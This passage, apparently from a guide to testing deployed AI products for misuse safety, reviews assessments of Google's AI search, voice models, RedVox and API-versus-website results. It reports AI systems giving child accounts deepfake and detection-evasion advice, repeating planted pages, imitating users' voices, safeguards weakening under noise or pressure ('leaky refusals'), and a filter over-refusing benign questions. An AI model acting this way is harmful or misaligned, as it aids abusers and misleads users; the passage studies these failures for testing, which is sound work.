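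In one series of searches, a tester asked about extreme weight loss and then about a mark on the knuckles. AI Overviews suggested skin conditions, while AI Mode linked the mark to the earlier searches and identified it as a sign of repeated vomiting. AI Overviews had less information because it responds to each search separately, which makes the cause of the difference harder to establish.

Google may also use a cheaper and faster model for Overviews. Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI assessments, raised this possibility in an interview for *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026), but added, "We don't know". Comparing only the first search in each session would show how much of the gap remains when neither feature has any context.

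Common Sense Media argues that AI Mode's better results prove Google could make AI Overviews safer. The argument is convincing for explicit suicidal statements, which need no context to recognise. But AI Mode did worse than AI Overviews on a test of social bias, scoring 1.45 against 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Testers therefore can't assume that the feature with better crisis responses will also be better at refusing to help a fraudster.

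### The deepfake prompts

Most of the assessment concerns harm to the user, but the 132 synthetic media prompts come close to a misuse test. They cover learning what a deepfake is, making one, avoiding detection, understanding the law and getting help as a victim. A safe search feature should help people understand the law and help victims find support, but it should not help anyone make or hide abusive images.

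Both features gave the child accounts step-by-step advice on making deepfakes, including named tools and tips for more convincing results. They did so even after searches about sexual blackmail and intimate images made without consent, and they complied more consistently when the tester gave an innocent reason for asking. Both also explained how to clone someone's voice and evade deepfake detection software.

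Testers got less help when they disclosed that someone had made or shared intimate images of them. AI Overviews frequently returned only links. When the features did answer, they sometimes gave a wrong helpline number or recommended British and Australian organisations to users in the US.

This is good evidence that both features can give harmful help to a child's account, but it doesn't show how often they do, because Common Sense Media published no failure rate for these prompts. The 132 prompts also cover both features and both ages, so each feature may have received only about 66, spread over all the stages.

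The results also can't show whether search is less protected than Google's chatbot, because the assessment didn't include the Gemini app. As of 5 December 2026, no published results were found from a misuse test that put the same requests to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app.

It is also unclear how much more the answers helped than an ordinary search would have. Some cited YouTube tutorials, which a bully could have found without AI. But with an Overview, he doesn't have to choose a tool or watch the videos.

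### Google's objections and the limits of the test

In *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (Axios, 2026), Google said the assessment relied on a narrow range of "ambiguous and contrived" questions, unlike people's actual searches. Some prompts were ambiguous. One tester asked how a parent could get into an email account after the tester was "gone", which could refer to a long trip. The objection is much weaker for explicit statements about suicide, of which AI Overviews missed 29%.

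How often people type such queries affects how many people a failure would harm, but not whether the feature responds properly to them. Misuse tests will always look contrived if they are judged by how common their queries are, since very few searches come from people planning a crime.

Google also said it couldn't recreate or verify the findings. AI answers vary between runs, and Google told Common Sense Media before publication that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Common Sense Media hadn't checked those changes, which may have fixed some of the failures. Testing with new prompts would show whether the changes work more widely than the removal of the liver summaries did.

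The assessment has several other limits:

- **Location:** All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Google adapts answers to the user's location.
- **Accounts:** The testers used consumer accounts, not school ones, although Google confirmed that the AI experience is the same for all users, according to The Next Web. Torney told Education Week (2026) that students who aren't logged in might get less appropriate results.
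- **Threshold:** Common Sense Media chose the 95% standard itself, partly from what human crisis lines achieve. The gap between the two features doesn't depend on it.
- **Funding:** Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so it takes money connected with Google's competitors. It maintains that funders have no role in its tests, and it has also criticised ChatGPT and Claude.

Google flagged and removed many of the test accounts during the testing, which suggests that its account monitoring covers Search, at least for logged-in users. The removals also make independent testing harder, and Common Sense Media wants Google to give safety researchers protected accounts.

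### Scam numbers in AI answers

Criminals can exploit a search answer by writing the pages it draws on, without typing a query. In 2025, a businessman named Alex Rivlin, who wanted to book a cruise shuttle, called a number that an AI Overview gave for Royal Caribbean. Android Authority reported that he gave his card details to the person who answered and that unauthorised charges followed. The Washington Post found the same number presented as the number for other cruise lines, including Disney's, according to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*.

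Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), drawing on an investigation by Wired, explains that scammers probably publish their numbers beside a company's name on several obscure websites. The tactic may work especially well when the company has no real phone number. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes someone who called a supposed helpline for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service that offers support only by chat.

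Scammers were planting false customer service numbers in search results before AI answers existed. *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024) found apparent impostors in Google's "People also ask" boxes. A group that knew Google well needed about 22 minutes to get a false business number displayed prominently. A test should therefore compare AI answers with ordinary results before attributing the problem to the model. An AI Overview may still be more dangerous because it can present one number as the answer, while a page of links gives the user a chance to notice the company's own site.

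People also use search to check whether something is a scam. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes an AI Overview that wrongly identified a fraudulent email as legitimate. This failure is particularly serious because it removes the doubt that made the person search.

All of these are individual cases. As of 5 December 2026, no published estimate was found of how often AI Overviews give scam numbers.

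### How models handle unreliable pages

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Google's SafeSearch filter, measured the underlying weakness in experimental search systems using 300 harmless queries. For each query, the researchers added one unreliable page to the genuine search results. A system failed if its answer had the harmful effect that the page was meant to produce. The test had 60 cases for each of five risks: hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation.

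The team tested 17 models. When given a fixed set of search results, the models failed 63.1% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the time. When the models could run further searches themselves, the average fell to 49.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in that design, 4.6%, compared with 19.8% with fixed results. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell to 77.8%, and to 57.4% in a third design that broke the question into parts and searched repeatedly. Further searches probably help because the model can check a doubtful claim against other pages.

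These percentages don't measure how often people get bad answers. The team kept a test case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave a safe answer without the unreliable page and failed with it, which made high failure rates likely. The cases are better suited to comparing designs. Unreliable pages aren't rare, though. In a separate sample, 4.3% of highly ranked results came from content farms (sites that publish large amounts of shallow material) or similar sources.

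Warning the model about unreliable pages barely helped. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the pages first cut failures by roughly half, although it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. GPT-4.1-mini can recognise many unreliable pages when that is its only task, but it often repeats their claims when writing an answer. A company that only adds a warning to the system prompt should expect much less protection than one that screens pages separately.

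Dong and colleagues didn't test commercial search products, because an outsider can't insert a page into their results. AI Mode resembles the designs that did better in that it runs multiple searches, but Google's ranking and spam filters also affect what reaches the model. Google could run this test on both features itself, without putting anything false on the public web.

### What to test

1. **Help for someone with harmful aims.** Put the same aims to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app as full questions. Then repeat each search with Google's "Web" filter, which shows only links, to see what the AI answer adds.
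2. **Responses to people in crisis.** Score these separately, because a bare list of links can be a pass in a misuse test but is a failure when someone is suicidal, especially if the links lead to forums where people discuss suicide, as happened in one of Common Sense Media's tests of AI Mode.
3. **False contact details.** Ask for the customer service numbers of 200 companies, including some that have no phone line, and check each answer against the company's own website.

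Besides the usual date, location and account, the tester should record the SafeSearch setting and which feature answered, and save the whole page. In AI Mode, the tester should start a new session for each item unless the test is about the effect of context, because an earlier harmful question could make the next answer more cautious.

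## Testing voice

Companies build voice assistants in two ways, and safety tests in text are a much better guide to the older design than to the newer one. In the older design, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The model handles only text, so a typed test should predict its behaviour fairly well, as long as the transcripts are accurate. A filter can also check the same text that the model handles.

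In the newer design, a single model takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example, a single neural network that processes text, images and audio. GPT-4o could answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. A system like this may still produce a transcript for its filters, but the model doesn't work from that transcript, so the model and the filters may interpret the same speech differently.

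A transcript leaves out some of what matters in speech. "I'm going to kill my brother" looks the same in writing whether the speaker is laughing or furious, and a filter can't detect from the words alone that the speaker is a child. A transcript of the model's reply also doesn't show whether it spoke an innocent sentence in a threatening or seductive voice. Background noise can change how the model interprets speech, and users can interrupt it halfway through a refusal.

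Speed also makes filtering harder. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a filter that takes four seconds lets the user hear ten words first. That is enough for a racist insult or a sexual remark to a child, though ten words of weapon instructions would be of little use. Testers should measure how much of a harmful reply the user hears before it stops.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

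In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice feature mostly by reusing its existing text tests. A speech synthesiser read the prompts aloud, GPT-4o answered, and a classifier scored a transcript of the answer. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers on 95% of the tests in text and 93% in audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests on 81% in text and 82% in audio.

OpenAI's conclusion that refusals carry over strongly from text to audio seems fair, but the same figures show that unsafe answers rose from about 5% in text to about 7% in audio. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, so the rise could be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent, OpenAI would have needed roughly 1,100 prompts in each format to distinguish a 2-point gap from chance, though fewer would be enough if it compared the results prompt by prompt.

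Synthetic speech is also easier to understand than most real speech. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech may lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real conversations. The company did test accents, using 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, and found no difference in how consistently GPT-4o refused.

Noise was more of a problem. OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened with poor audio, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, deliberately or not. It gave no figures, so the effect could be tiny or serious. But these conditions are normal for a phone in a car or a speaker in a kitchen, and the 93% probably overstates how safe GPT-4o was in them.

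More than 100 people from outside OpenAI also red-teamed the model between March and June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them and looked for problems including fraud and impersonation. They used an internal tool for the first three phases. In the fourth, 65 of them held live conversations in the iPhone app's voice mode, so that version of the product gets at least the grade "stated test". Red teaming of the API was still under way when OpenAI published the card.

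The testing found a risk that text models don't have: on rare occasions, GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice without being asked. A fraudster with a recording of someone's daughter could use that ability to impersonate her. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, created with actors, and added a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and blocks any other voice.

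In OpenAI's tests, this classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. In everyday use, most alarms would probably be false because real imitations are so rare. Still, this is the right kind of safeguard for the newer design because it works on the sound itself.

OpenAI relied on its existing text filter to catch harmful words, running it on transcripts of both sides of the conversation. The company set stricter limits on erotic and violent speech than on text because hearing such material may affect people more than reading it. A test that gives voice and chat the same requests might therefore find that voice refuses some that chat allows, which isn't necessarily over-refusal.

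OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify strangers by their voices, an ability that a stalker with a recording could use. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one.

Red teamers worried that false claims would be more convincing when spoken with feeling. In a survey experiment with more than 3,800 people in the US, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a human. Both AI effects had almost disappeared a week later. This is mildly reassuring about political campaigns but much less so about fraud, because a scam call has to work for only a few minutes and software can make thousands of calls at once.

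### GPT-Live: tests designed for speech

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the successors to the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live-1 is for paid users and GPT-Live-1 mini is for free users. Both can listen while they speak, so they don't have to wait for the user to finish a turn. They can also pass harder requests to OpenAI's text models. OpenAI tested them with this delegation switched on, as it is in the product.

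One of the two sets of prompts used recordings of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and turned them into speech. Each table cell shows the older voice model's score followed by its successor's. The scores appear to be the percentage of replies that followed OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-Live-1, real recordings | Mini, real recordings | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech | Mini, synthetic speech |
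|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74 → 97 | 60 → 94 | 63 → 97 | 63 → 97 |
| Sexual content | 96 → 97 | 97 → 95 | 76 → 97 | 85 → 95 |
| Personal data | 96 → 96 | 95 → 95 | 90 → 97 | 79 → 97 |
| Self-harm | 89 → 96 | 81 → 92 | 72 → 98 | 71 → 96 |
| Mental health | 90 → 90 | 78 → 84 | 57 → 84 | 47 → 81 |
| Emotional reliance | 88 → 82 | 78 → 78 | 72 → 91 | 72 → 89 |
| Hate | Not published | Not published | 87 → 100 | 82 → 98 |
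| Gore | Not published | Not published | 61 → 97 | 80 → 96 |

On real recordings, the failure rate for illicit behaviour, the category closest to misuse, fell from 26% to 3% for paid users and from 40% to 6% for free users.

Some of that improvement probably comes from OpenAI building the tests around cases that the older voice models handled badly. Suppose two models are equally safe, but each fails on a different tenth of requests. A test made from the first model's failures would make the second look far safer. The new scores are therefore more informative than the gains. Getting 97% on requests that the previous model often handled badly is a good result, even if that model did better than 74% in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that neither test set measures how often failures happen in practice.

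Scores on the two sets differ most for emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 91% on synthetic speech and 82% on real recordings. OpenAI says this is because real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing. This is a good reason to use real recordings, although scores for illicit behaviour were almost the same on both sets. OpenAI also says the fall from 88% to 82% wasn't statistically significant. Without the number of recordings, readers can't tell how large a fall the test could have detected.

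It is also slightly unclear whether the model received audio or a transcript when tested on the real recordings. OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, generating a response and evaluating it. The transcript may have been only for the scorer, as the name "voice-native evaluations" suggests. If the model received the transcript instead of the recording, the test would have missed tone and noise entirely. For the synthetic set, OpenAI's description makes clear that the model received audio.

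The GPT-Live card doesn't show whether voice is more or less safe than text. OpenAI aimed for the voice safeguards "to be on par with" those for its text models, but the scores compare the new models only with older voice models. They can't be compared with scores from a text model's card either, because the prompts differ. The record should read: "No published comparison between voice and text was found in the GPT-Live card, checked on 5 December 2026." OpenAI published more about how voice compares with text for GPT-4o in 2024.

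ChatGPT's voice mode gets the grade "published result" for illicit behaviour. Fraud is harder to grade because OpenAI published no figures for red teamers' attempts at scams, manipulation and impersonation. The illicit behaviour prompts may include fraud, and a tester could ask OpenAI whether they do. Red teamers also tested how the models responded to voices that sounded like children's, but OpenAI published no figures for those tests either.

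### What happens during a live conversation

OpenAI's system checks the user's speech and the model's replies during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text, or, when the risk is higher, end the conversation.

These seem like sensible options, but the card has no data on how well they work. The system-level protections were off when the red teamers attacked the models, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they were on for the scored tests. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many harmful replies the live checks catch, or how many words users hear before a check catches one.

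The responses also need testing. A helpline number on the screen doesn't help someone talking through earphones with the phone in a pocket. If the system steers a reply, the listener may notice only a change of subject, and a tester reading the transcript might score it as an ordinary answer.

When a voice model can delegate requests to another model, testers have another thing to check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the company's "High" level of dangerous capability on its own. When a GPT-Live model passes a request to a stronger text model, OpenAI relies on the text model's safeguards, so this is an inherited assessment. OpenAI also has automated monitors for biology and chemistry that can end the call.

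That reasoning is sound if the text model gets the same information as it would in a typed chat. But if the voice model rephrased an obviously malicious request as a neutral question, the text model might not refuse. OpenAI published no separate results for delegated requests. A tester could check for this problem by sending the same requests directly to the text model and comparing the answers.

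### What the other voice cards contain

Since May, developers have been able to build their own voice products with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. According to OpenAI's launch post, the model has the same session classifiers as the company's live translation model, and developers can add their own guardrails. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, covers a comparable Google model.

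| | GPT-4o card (August 2024) | GPT-Live card (July 2026) | GPT-Realtime-2 launch post (May 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Automated tests and red teaming | Automated tests and red teaming | None described | Automated and human evaluations, red teaming |
| Safety scores | Audio compared with text | Compared with older voice models | None | None |
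| Severe risks | Tested directly, mostly in text | Partly inherited from text models | Not discussed | Inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Live safeguards | Transcript filters and a voice classifier | Checks that can steer, interrupt or end a conversation | Classifiers that can halt a session | None described |

The Gemini card supports labeling the model "stated test". Google published capability scores for the model, including 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning about 1,000 recordings. To assess severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hadn't reached any critical level, and on tests showing that Flash Live was less capable. As with other inherited assessments, this is reasonable evidence about weapons but not about fraud.

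Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and the later card for 3.5 Flash give safety scores for Google's general models, but none for audio.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's capability score was 95.9% with "thinking" set to high and 70.5% with it set to minimal. GPT-Realtime-2 has five reasoning settings and defaults to low to keep the conversation moving. A model that thinks less may also be worse at recognising a harmful request, or it may understand less and refuse more. Either way, a test at the highest setting could be a poor guide to a product that uses the lowest, so testers should record the setting.

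Google has since followed the March model with two new conversation models, announced on 15 September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). One of them powers the voice mode Gemini Live and features in Gmail and Keep, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*. Gemini Live's current grade should be in the card for the whole Gemini 3.8 Audio family, which Google DeepMind's index dates to 24 September.

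The same card covers two text-to-speech models, which need a different test. They read out scripts that someone else has written, so they raise much the same question as translators about whether to reproduce a threat or a scam faithfully. The conversation models' refusal scores, if the card has any, wouldn't settle that question.

Amazon's Alexa+ is harder to match with a card because it uses several models, including Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. A card for any one model would cover only some of Alexa+'s answers. A tester would need a result for Alexa+ itself, with Amazon's instructions and filters in place.

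### RedVox: an outside test of eight models

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, first reviewed developers' documents for 38 models that accept speech and can answer freely. Only 11 models had a documented safety evaluation, and the documents for three others mentioned safety without specifying the languages. Developers reported safety testing in languages other than English for just three models.

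The team then built its own test, RedVox. Fifty-two volunteer researchers prepared harmful prompts and recorded them in their own voices, in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. About two-thirds of the published prompts are requests for unsafe help on subjects such as crime, drugs and weapons. The rest are invitations to agree with a stereotype, which is a problem but not really misuse.

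| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Understood and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 72.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 62.3% |
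| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 58.9% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three. "Controversial" covers borderline replies, such as weapons advice that is legal in some countries and illegal in others.

"Safe by accident" is the label for harmless replies to misunderstood requests, such as when someone asks how to make a gun and the model explains how to make gum.

GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 1.1%, but it also gave by far the most safe replies to requests it had misunderstood, at 9.9% of all requests. If we count only safe replies to requests the model understood, Qwen3-Omni comes first. If GPT-Realtime-2 had understood the other 9.9% and treated them like the rest, its unsafe rate would have risen only to about 1.2%. If it had helped with all of them, the rate would have been 11%. The true figure is probably much nearer 1.2%, unless the requests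 it misheard were also the ones it was most likely to help with.

The accidents are also bad for honest users, such as someone who can't get the model to understand a threat they have received. In the full set of recordings, GPT-Realtime-2 seemed to have particular trouble understanding people who spoke English as a second language.

Across all eight models, 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The open models account for most of this gap. Voxtral's rate reached 28% in French and Spanish, about 15 points higher than in English. All five languages are widely spoken and closely related, so unsafe replies may be more common in languages with less training data.

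### What RedVox can't show

In roughly three-quarters of the published items, the harmful words were typed and the audio contained only silence or noise. The headline rates therefore mostly reflect how models respond to a written request accompanied by a sound file. Savoldi and colleagues also reported results for the spoken items separately. Speech was the weakest condition overall, with 10% to 44% of replies unsafe or controversial, depending on the model.

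Most of the open models gave more harmful or borderline replies to the same written request when a silent recording was attached. For Voxtral the increase was as much as 20%. Since nothing else had changed, the audio itself must have weakened the safeguards. A good result for typed requests may therefore not apply to the same model in an app that keeps the microphone open.

The comparison between speech and text is less controlled, because in the spoken version the volunteer read the harmful content aloud and typed a short follow-up question, while the text version had everything in one message. People speak their whole request to a voice assistant, but no item in the test was entirely spoken. The team avoided this because models understand spoken instructions less well, and the misunderstandings would have made the results harder to interpret. That was reasonable for comparing models, but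 a test of a product has to include those misunderstandings.

GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a transcript of each spoken prompt. Its judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 250 replies, but the company that makes it also makes the model with the lowest unsafe rate. RedVox also left out long conversations, deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, and legitimate requests that a model might wrongly refuse. So although a low score is a bad sign, a high score doesn't show that a model would handle these cases well.

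### Running a matched test of voice

The tester needs at least three versions of each harmful request: typed into the company's chatbot, spoken clearly to its voice assistant, and spoken to the assistant with realistic background noise. Comparing the first two shows the effect of voice, and comparing the last two shows how much the result depends on a quiet room. Harmless requests should go through the same three conditions. If the assistant misunderstands 10% of them, the tester has a baseline for how often it passes a harmful test because it misunderstood the request.

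Playing the same recorded prompts to every product makes the comparison fairer. It also lets testers change one thing at a time, for example by recording the same sentence in a calm voice, an angry voice and a voice that sounds like a child's. An adult actor or a synthetic voice can provide the child's voice, so no child has to take part.

Human recordings are preferable for at least part of the test, but they are harder to get than written prompts. Only half of the RedVox volunteers agreed to let the team publish their data. In a later questionnaire, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and many feared that someone would recognise their voice. Savoldi and colleagues asked volunteers separately for permission to include them in the study and permission to publish their data, and other testers should do the same.

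The tester should save the audio of every reply as well as the transcript, and note three things that a written test wouldn't need: whether the assistant recognized the request correctly, how many harmful words it spoke before stopping, and whether the tone changed the meaning. The first is easy to check in many apps because they display a transcription of the user's speech.

Interruptions need their own small test because the RedVox design can't detect the problem OpenAI noticed with them in GPT-4o two years ago. The tester could interrupt a refusal at fixed points with a harmless remark and see whether the assistant goes back to refusing.

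### Toys and voice cloning

Many voice products come from companies that didn't develop the model inside them. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG published tests of AI toys that talk to children. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale within weeks after what it described as a safety review.

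GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers on 93% of OpenAI's audio tests, but that result was not good evidence about the bear. The toy had its own instructions and its users were small children, so a model could follow every rule OpenAI tests for and still be unsuitable for it. For example, an adult who asks where people usually keep matches should get an answer, but a toy should probably tell a four-year-old to ask a parent.

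This case mainly concerns harm to the user, but it is also relevant to misuse safeguards. The suspension came after outsiders had bought the toy and published what it said, so any monitoring OpenAI had in place hadn't kept the bear out of the shops. That doesn't settle who should have tested the toy before it went on sale. OpenAI has since added child-like voices to its red teaming, at least for GPT-Live, but a toy maker that uses a different model can't rely on that work.

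Voice cloning has a different problem because copying a voice is the whole purpose of the product. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, examined six cloning services in March 2025. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had steps that made cloning without consent harder.

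A chat-style misuse test would largely miss voice-cloning fraud, because the script for a fraudulent call can be as innocent as "Mum, it's me, I've lost my phone", and no filter should block that sentence. The safeguard has to check whether the person whose voice is being copied consented. General voice assistants avoid the issue by offering only preset voices, and OpenAI reports that GPT-Live already followed its policies on cloning and impersonation before any extra work.

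The Consumer Reports results are 21 months old, and any of the six services may have changed its checks. The test is fairly easy to repeat. Two colleagues who have agreed to take part can each try to clone the other's voice from an ordinary recording, without completing the consent step on the other's behalf. If the service produces the clone, it fails the test, even if it asked the user to tick a box.

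## Checking that safeguards work in each released product

A feature can pass its tests before release and later lose its protection by accident. The company may add a new button for the same model and forget to connect the filter, or switch to a model that handles some requests worse. An outside developer may also leave out a safeguard that the model maker's own chatbot has, which may be what happened with the talking teddy bear.

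Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, measured how much replacing a model can change test results. In May and June 2026, they had an AI model hold long conversations with chatbots and try to obtain six kinds of harmful content. Google released a new Flash model partway through, so they repeated the API tests on it. The overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but successful attempts to get self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4, and successful attempts to get help with bullying children rose from 1 of 6 to all 6. A product team that looked only at the overall rate would have missed both changes. The size of the bullying change is uncertain because there were only six conversations, all with the same aim.

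Keeping an old model in a product carries risks because the product doesn't get the improvements in later versions. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content, which Anthropic's rules forbid, in response to all 10 direct requests. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, but it still received about 1.17 million API requests on one day in August. Scott's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about Opus 4.6 itself.

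### Who supplies each safeguard

Anyone who builds a product on a company's API gets the model's refusal training. The other layers depend on the seller.

| Seller | On by default | What the customer can change | What the customer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Checks on biology and cybersecurity requests | Some cybersecurity limits, with approval | Moderation of other content, system instructions, safety identifiers |
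| Anthropic | Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters | Approved organisations can use Mythos instead | System instructions, screening of inputs, user IDs |
| Google | A child safety filter | Filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content | System instructions and, on Google Cloud, Model Armor |
| Microsoft Azure, for OpenAI's models | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, except with Whisper | How strict the filters are, though turning them off requires approval | System instructions |

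The defaults matter because a small team may never change them. According to Google's documentation, the four adjustable filters for the Gemini 3 models were off unless the developer turned them on, whereas Azure's are on by default. A developer who moved an app from Azure to the Gemini API could lose a layer of protection without deleting anything. Providers revise these defaults, so a tester should ask the product's maker which settings it uses.

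OpenAI offers its general moderation tool as a separate service, as Steel and colleagues point out, so a developer has to send text to it and decide what to do with the result. Steel and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to the seller or to another host. If an app uses a broker, there is one more company that might change something.

Sellers also watch for abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and influence campaigns. Google monitors logs, user feedback and social media for signs of misuse of its consumer products. That description doesn't cover products that other companies build on Gemini, so those companies can't assume that Google is watching their users.

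### Why an API test can't replace a product test

Steel and colleagues tested three companies' APIs and websites using the same harmful aims, with 60 conversations for each. Meta had no public API for its assistant, so they tested only its website. The table shows how often the attacking model obtained the harmful content in full.

| Company | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 62% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 62% | 38% |
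| Anthropic | 2% | 7% |
| Meta | Not available | 5% |

This comes close to a matched test, although it covers only chat. ChatGPT's website looks much safer than OpenAI's API, but the website mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 24-point gap comes from the website's safeguards. Anthropic's figures differ by only three successes, one against four, which could easily be chance.

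Meta's rate was low, but its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message. A tester who counted only harmful answers would call this result excellent, even though a student with a legitimate question about extremism might get no answer.

Testing a model through its API can make the released product look safer or less safe than it is. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations. GPT-4o referred them to outside help 40 times as often on ChatGPT's website as through the API. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse on the website. When the team repeated a test through the same API two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed.

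*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google performed through APIs and on chatbot websites. On nine tests of ability, bias and flattery, the models scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Trying to match the websites by adding leaked or publicly circulated system prompts and changing the available settings didn't reliably remove the difference. None of the tests measured misuse, but a company that wants to know how its website behaves has to test the website.

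### The dispute over chatbots' election answers

This problem became a public argument just before the US midterm elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR on 2 November, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The story relied partly on a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, conducted for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

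Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, covers 151,872 answers to questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

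Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG did part of the research through an API. IFPG said it had found Claude's answers through the API and on the web comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report.

Both statements could be true. Suppose IFPG had found errors in 33 of 100 API answers and 25 of 100 website answers. The 95% confidence interval for that 8-point gap would run from about −5 to 20 points, so the testers could fairly call the results comparable even if the website was much better. As of 5 December 2026, we found no published figures from the comparison. IFPG could settle most of the argument by releasing the number of questions and both error rates.

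It also matters which safeguards were missing. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on claude.ai to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. Such instructions might stop Claude from recommending a candidate, but they wouldn't correct a wrong registration deadline. A web search might correct it if it found the right page. Anthropic's objection would be much stronger if the company named the safeguard and showed how the error rate changed when it was on.

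NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, using three invented New York voters. All five declined at first to recommend candidates, so a tester who scored only the first reply would have passed them all. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal voter and the conservative one. IFPG's researchers call these "leaky refusals".

OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. OpenAI has a fair point about how often this happens, but NPR applied such mild pressure that an impatient voter might do the same by accident.

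OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that The Washington Post still found significant errors when it collected more than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Most of these findings concern accuracy rather than misuse, but any announced safeguard can be checked the same way.

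### How X restricted Grok's image editing

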